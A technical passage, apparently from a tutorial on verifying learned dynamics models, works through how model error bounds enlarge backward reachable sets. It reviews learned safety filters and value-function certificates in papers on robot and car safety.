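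For the small network f(x) = |x| − 1.5 on D = [−3, 3], with U = [1.25, 1.5] and e = 0.1, the enlarged region is [1.15, 1.6]. An output in this range requires |x| to be between 2.65 and 3.1, which leaves [−3, −2.65] and [2.65, 3] in D. The model's preimage of U contains only the states in D with |x| ≥ 2.75. The model maps states with |x| between 2.65 and 2.75 outside U, but the real system might send them into U.

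To prove that the system reaches a goal, the analyst makes the opposite change and shrinks the goal to the points whose whole neighbourhood of radius e lies inside it. If U is the goal, it shrinks to [1.35, 1.4], and the real system is certain to reach U from [2.85, 2.9] and its mirror image. If the goal is narrower than 2e, no points remain, and the system is not certain to reach it from any state.

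The intervals [2.65, 3] and [2.85, 2.9] are the same as the "some action" and "every action" sets for actions between −0.1 and 0.1. A model error of at most e acts like a disturbance of that size, so the enlarged region gives the may set and the shrunken one gives the must set.

### Enlarging again at every step

The real system can depart from the model at every step, so the enlargement has to be repeated:

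P₁ = f⁻¹(U + e), P₂ = f⁻¹(P₁ + e), and so on.

In the example, P₁ + e contains only states with |x| of at least 2.55, and f outputs only values in [−1.5, 1.5], so P₂ is empty. The initial set I = [−1, 1] intersects neither U nor P₁. The real successors stay within [−1.6, 1.6], well inside D. Every real system within 0.1 of this model therefore stays safe for all time when it starts in I.

The same proof works for any e below 0.625. At e = 0.625 it breaks down at the state 0, where the model predicts −1.5 but the real system may go to −2.125. From there the model predicts 0.625, and a second error of the same size takes the real system to 1.25, the edge of U.

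The same rule applies to a finite abstraction if the analyst enlarges each target cell by e before computing its preimage. With the six cells of length 1, the backward search still proves safety for any e below 0.5, though the coarse cells make this limit lower than it would otherwise be.

Model errors widen the backward set more in contracting systems than in expanding ones. For x' = 0.5x, going back ten steps widens the set by 2,046e at each end. Enlarging only U, by e, would widen it by 1,024e and miss states from which the real system can reach U. For x' = 2x, the widening never exceeds e for any number of steps.

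### Where the bound could come from

The rule requires an error bound that holds at every state in D, and a low average error on test data does not provide one. If the engineer has the system's equations and trained f only as a convenient replacement for them, a verifier can bound the difference between f and the equations over all of D.

Without equations for the real system, the engineer can bound the model's error using measurements and a limit on how fast f and the real system change with x. Suppose neither changes by more than 1 per unit of x, and the engineer measures the real system at 150 evenly spaced states in [−3, 3]. The error then changes by at most 2 per unit of x, and every state is within 0.02 of a measurement. If the largest measured error is 0.06, the error anywhere is at most 0.06 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.1. With six state variables, the same spacing takes about 10¹³ measurements.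 The limit on the real system's rate of change is also an assumption, and a system with impacts, such as a foot striking the ground, may not have one.

Statistical methods need fewer measurements but give weaker guarantees. For example, they can provide a bound that the model's error on new data from the same source will exceed only 5% of the time. The states that lead to U may be among that 5%, particularly if the engineer avoided dangerous states when collecting the data.

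The bound also doesn't cover states outside D. If f maps every state in D to a point in D at least e from its edge, the real system can't leave D. Otherwise the analyst can treat everything outside D as unsafe, which adds to the tube every state whose predicted successor is outside D or within e of its edge. Choosing a larger D doesn't help if it extends beyond the training data, where predictions can be far off, as they were for Forets and Schilling's parabola network.

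### A certified model of a running robot

Albool and Shoukry proved results about a simplified model of Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and measured only part of the difference between the model and the simulator. The robot has 17 state variables and 6 actions, and its controller is a network with one hidden layer of 128 Bernstein neurons.

They ran the controller 50 times, and the robot fell in 8 of the runs. They analysed 5 of the falls. For each, they defined the target as a forward tilt of at least 1 radian at a time step just after the robot tipped past that angle. They replaced each simulator step with an affine map around the recorded motion. Merging these maps with the controller gave a network with two layers per step, or 40 layers for the 20 steps in one second of motion.

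BernBRS then computed which states in a box around the recorded state lead to the fall, for 1 to 20 steps back and two box sizes. In the larger box, the tilt could vary by 0.16 radians and the forward speed by 1.6 metres per second in either direction. None of the 200 runs produced a set inconsistent with the sampled states of the merged network.

To check the affine maps, Albool and Shoukry compared the path the maps generate with the recorded one. For four falls, the two paths differed by at most 0.04 half-widths of the smaller box. For the fifth, they differed by up to 1.6 half-widths, so the path left the box. This check covers only one path through each series of boxes. From another state in the box, the robot's foot may touch the ground at a different time, which a fixed affine map per step can't represent. Some states of the merged model reached values of about a million, a sign that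 the model had moved far from anything the robot could do.

Albool and Shoukry state that their sets guarantee nothing about MuJoCo or a physical robot. They sampled states that BernBRS had certified to fall and replayed them in MuJoCo, which tests those states but not the rest of the set. To apply the enlargement rule, they would need a bound on the difference between the affine map and the simulator over the whole region that the states can occupy at each step. To keep the claim that some states must fall, they would also have to shrink the target.

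### A value function in place of a backward set

Some robots observe their surroundings only through cameras, so their engineers have no short list of state variables to model. The engineers can instead train a world model, which consists of an encoder and a learned dynamics model. The encoder turns images into a list of numbers z, called the latent state, and the dynamics model predicts the next latent state z' from z and the action a.

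In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) use such models to detect and prevent failures that are hard to write as inequalities, such as spilling the contents of a bag. They label images as safe or failed and train a classifier l(z) to be negative for failures. The region where l is negative serves as U. One of their latent states has 544 numbers and another has about 98,000, far too many for a grid or an exact preimage, so they train another network, V, to approximate the backward reachable tube.

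V should satisfy the safety Bellman equation:

V(z) = min{ l(z), max over a of V(z') }.

The value at z is negative if z is already a failure state or if every action leads to a state with a negative value. The desired solution is the highest minimum of l that the controller can achieve along the trajectory. The states where this solution is negative form the tube from which no controller can avoid U, which Mitchell calls the minimal backward tube.

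In the small network, let l(x) = |x − 1.375| − 0.125, which is negative inside U and otherwise gives the distance to U. Because the policy is fixed, V(x) is the minimum of l along the trajectory from x, with no maximum over actions. The state 2.9 moves to 1.4, where l is −0.1, so V(2.9) = −0.1. The state 2.7 moves to 1.2, where l is 0.05, and never gets closer to U, so V(2.7) = 0.05.

### Why training gives no enclosure

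The Bellman equation has more than one solution. In the example, the constant function V = −1 also satisfies it, because l is never below −0.125 and the minimum of l and −1 is always −1. Nakamura and colleagues use a version with a discount factor γ slightly below 1, which has a unique solution:

V(z) = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min{ l(z), max over a of V(z') }.

The discount can only raise V, because it mixes in l(z), which is at least as large as the minimum. Some states from which failure is unavoidable can therefore get a positive value, even if the training solves the equation exactly. With γ = 0.99 in the example, the state 2.76 moves to 1.26, which is inside U, but its discounted value is 0.01 × 1.26 − 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.003. The set of states with negative values is thus an inner approximation of the tube, while a safety proof needs an outer one. Raising the threshold above zero can compensate,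 but the proof then depends on the threshold being high enough.

In practice, training solves the equation only approximately. It uses reinforcement learning to reduce the average error on sampled transitions, and the error can be large at unsampled states even when that average is small. The classifier and the world model add their own errors. Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfect solution would provide assurance only with respect to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

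The resulting error was measured on a simulated car that drives at constant speed and has to steer around a circular obstacle. The true tube is known because the car has only three state variables. The network trained from images wrongly classified 0.3% of all states as safe, which is about 1.4% of the truly unsafe states. A network trained on the true state misclassified 1.1% of all states this way, or 5% of the unsafe ones. Both are good approximations, but neither encloses the tube.

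### Latent safety filters

While the robot is running, a latent safety filter predicts the latent state that a proposed action would lead to and evaluates V there. If the value is below a threshold, the filter replaces the action with the safest one according to V.

Nakamura and colleagues tested the car from 250 states where a perfect controller could avoid the obstacle. The filter's safe actions avoided it from 240 of them, compared with 246 for a version with access to the true state. The team also trained a world model on data without right turns. In this case the missing data made the filter too cautious, because it treated states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car.

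A harder simulated task was to lift a green block from between two red blocks without knocking either over. The table gives the results of 50 attempts per method. SQRL is an alternative filter that estimates the risk of failure.

| Filter | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
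| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

A real robot arm had to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. The world model was trained on 1,300 recorded attempts, 1,000 of them with random actions. The filter reduced spills by 63.6% for a policy trained on a sealed bag, which matches a drop from 11 spills to 4 with 15 runs per method. Even with the filter, a fifth of the simulated attempts and about a quarter of the real ones failed.

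### Correcting for wrong predictions

A world model can wrongly predict that an unsafe action leads to a safe state. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on data in which a car never enters an unsafe rectangle. When the model predicted a drive into the rectangle, the predicted car jumped to a safe position elsewhere. A value function trained on such predictions learns to treat driving into the rectangle as safe.

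UNISafe trains several additional networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much their predictions differ. If the difference exceeds a threshold, UNISafe counts the transition as a failure and trains V to avoid it too. This resembles treating everything outside D as unsafe, except that the data determine the boundary of D.

UNISafe sets its threshold by conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to choose a cut-off with a known error rate. This guarantees that at least a chosen share of familiar transitions fall below the threshold, and so limits false alarms. It doesn't limit the number of unfamiliar transitions that UNISafe fails to detect, and those are the ones that matter for safety.

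Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, leave V as it is and adjust the threshold while the robot runs. After each step, their method, ACoFi, compares the value the network predicted for the action with the value computed from the next observation. If the prediction was too optimistic too often, the threshold rises. In the long run, at most a fraction α of the robot's ordinary actions lead to a value below the chosen safety margin, where the user sets α. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. It limits how often the learned V is low, which may differ from how often the robot actually fails.

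In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested both corrections on a simulated car with a slippery area in which it moves 1.5 times faster than in the training data. Both let the car crash. In UNISafe, the networks' predictions agreed even though all were wrong. In ACoFi, the predicted and updated values both came from a V trained on the wrong dynamics, so they agreed and the threshold did not rise in time.

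Their own filter measures the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder infers from the next image. It computes a radius from recent distances, searches for the lowest value of V within that radius of the next prediction, and intervenes if this value is too low to be safe. This amounts to the enlargement rule with a measured radius in place of e. In the slippery area, the prediction error rose at once, and the filter steered the car away in time.

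The filter differs from the rule in three ways, each of which removes the guarantee. It enlarges the set only for the next step, while V comes from the uncorrected model and ignores errors at later steps. It searches by gradient descent, which may miss the lowest value. Its radius is statistical, and the paper's theorem allows the error to exceed it on many steps. With the settings for a simulated robot arm, the theorem bounds the share of such steps in a run of T steps by 0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T, with at least 95% probability. For 100 steps the bound is 47%, whereas the enlargement rule allows no such steps.

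The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not be true once the filter starts intervening. Cao and Bansal say that their method reacts to errors and gives no formal safety guarantee.

The new filter works better in practice than the theorem suggests. In 480 tests on a real arm that throws a tomato into a bin, Cao and Bansal replayed recorded throws under several filters. When the camera images were delayed, the new filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best competing method. When the tomato was jerked from the dustpan, the new filter and UNISafe both rescued many throws, but ACoFi and the uncorrected filter rescued few. The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others but fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second. Replayed throws don't show whether the robot can finish its task after an intervention.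 In simulation, the new filter left more tasks unfinished when the model was wrong. UNISafe had fewer failures than the new filter but stalled more often.

### Value functions that a verifier has checked

A value function doesn't have to solve the Bellman equation to prove safety. It only has to satisfy two conditions that a verifier can check over the whole domain. Clement and colleagues use this approach, with the opposite sign convention: a state is certified if V(x) ≤ 0. For a fixed policy, the conditions are:

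- every certified state is safe;
- the successor of every certified state is also certified.

The two conditions together ensure that a trajectory starting in a certified state stays safe for all time. States that violate either condition form a preimage under a network that combines V with a learned model of the dynamics, so the certificate is correct exactly when that preimage is empty.

Earlier training methods looked for violations by gradient search, which explores only the neighbourhood of its starting points. If the search missed a violation, the method started a computationally intensive mixed-integer proof too early, and the proof failed. Clement and colleagues instead sample the whole domain, label each state by whether it violates a condition, and train a collection of decision trees on the labels. The trees divide the domain into boxes, and the boxes they consistently mark as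 violating approximate the preimage.

The algorithm draws states from these boxes, checks each one, and retrains V on the true violations. Because it checks each state, any harmless states the boxes may contain only waste samples, but the boxes shouldn't miss violations. When the algorithm finds no violations for a set number of rounds, the mixed-integer solver tries to prove that none exist. Clement and colleagues report faster convergence and generally larger certified regions on their benchmarks.

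A certificate then served as a filter for a small autonomous race car. The filter allows an action if the next state remains certified and otherwise switches to the backup policy for which the solver proved the conditions. The car had no recorded safety violations in a realistic simulation or on a real track that it had not driven before.

The proof covers the learned model of the car under the backup policy. To extend it to the car itself, Clement and colleagues assume that the model and the real dynamics are equal at every certified state (e = 0). In the small network, V(x) = |x + 0.75| − 1.95 certifies the states from −2.7 to 1.2, and both conditions hold for the model. But the model moves −2.7 to exactly 1.2, so a real system that differs by 0.1 can go to 1.3, which is inside U.

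This assumption is unnecessary if the second condition is strengthened to require that every state within e of the predicted successor is also certified. The mixed-integer program then needs one more continuous variable per state variable, and the certified region may shrink. With e = 0.1, the function V(x) = |x + 0.7| − 1.9 meets the stronger condition. It certifies the states from −2.6 to 1.2, whose real successors all lie between −1.6 and 1.2.
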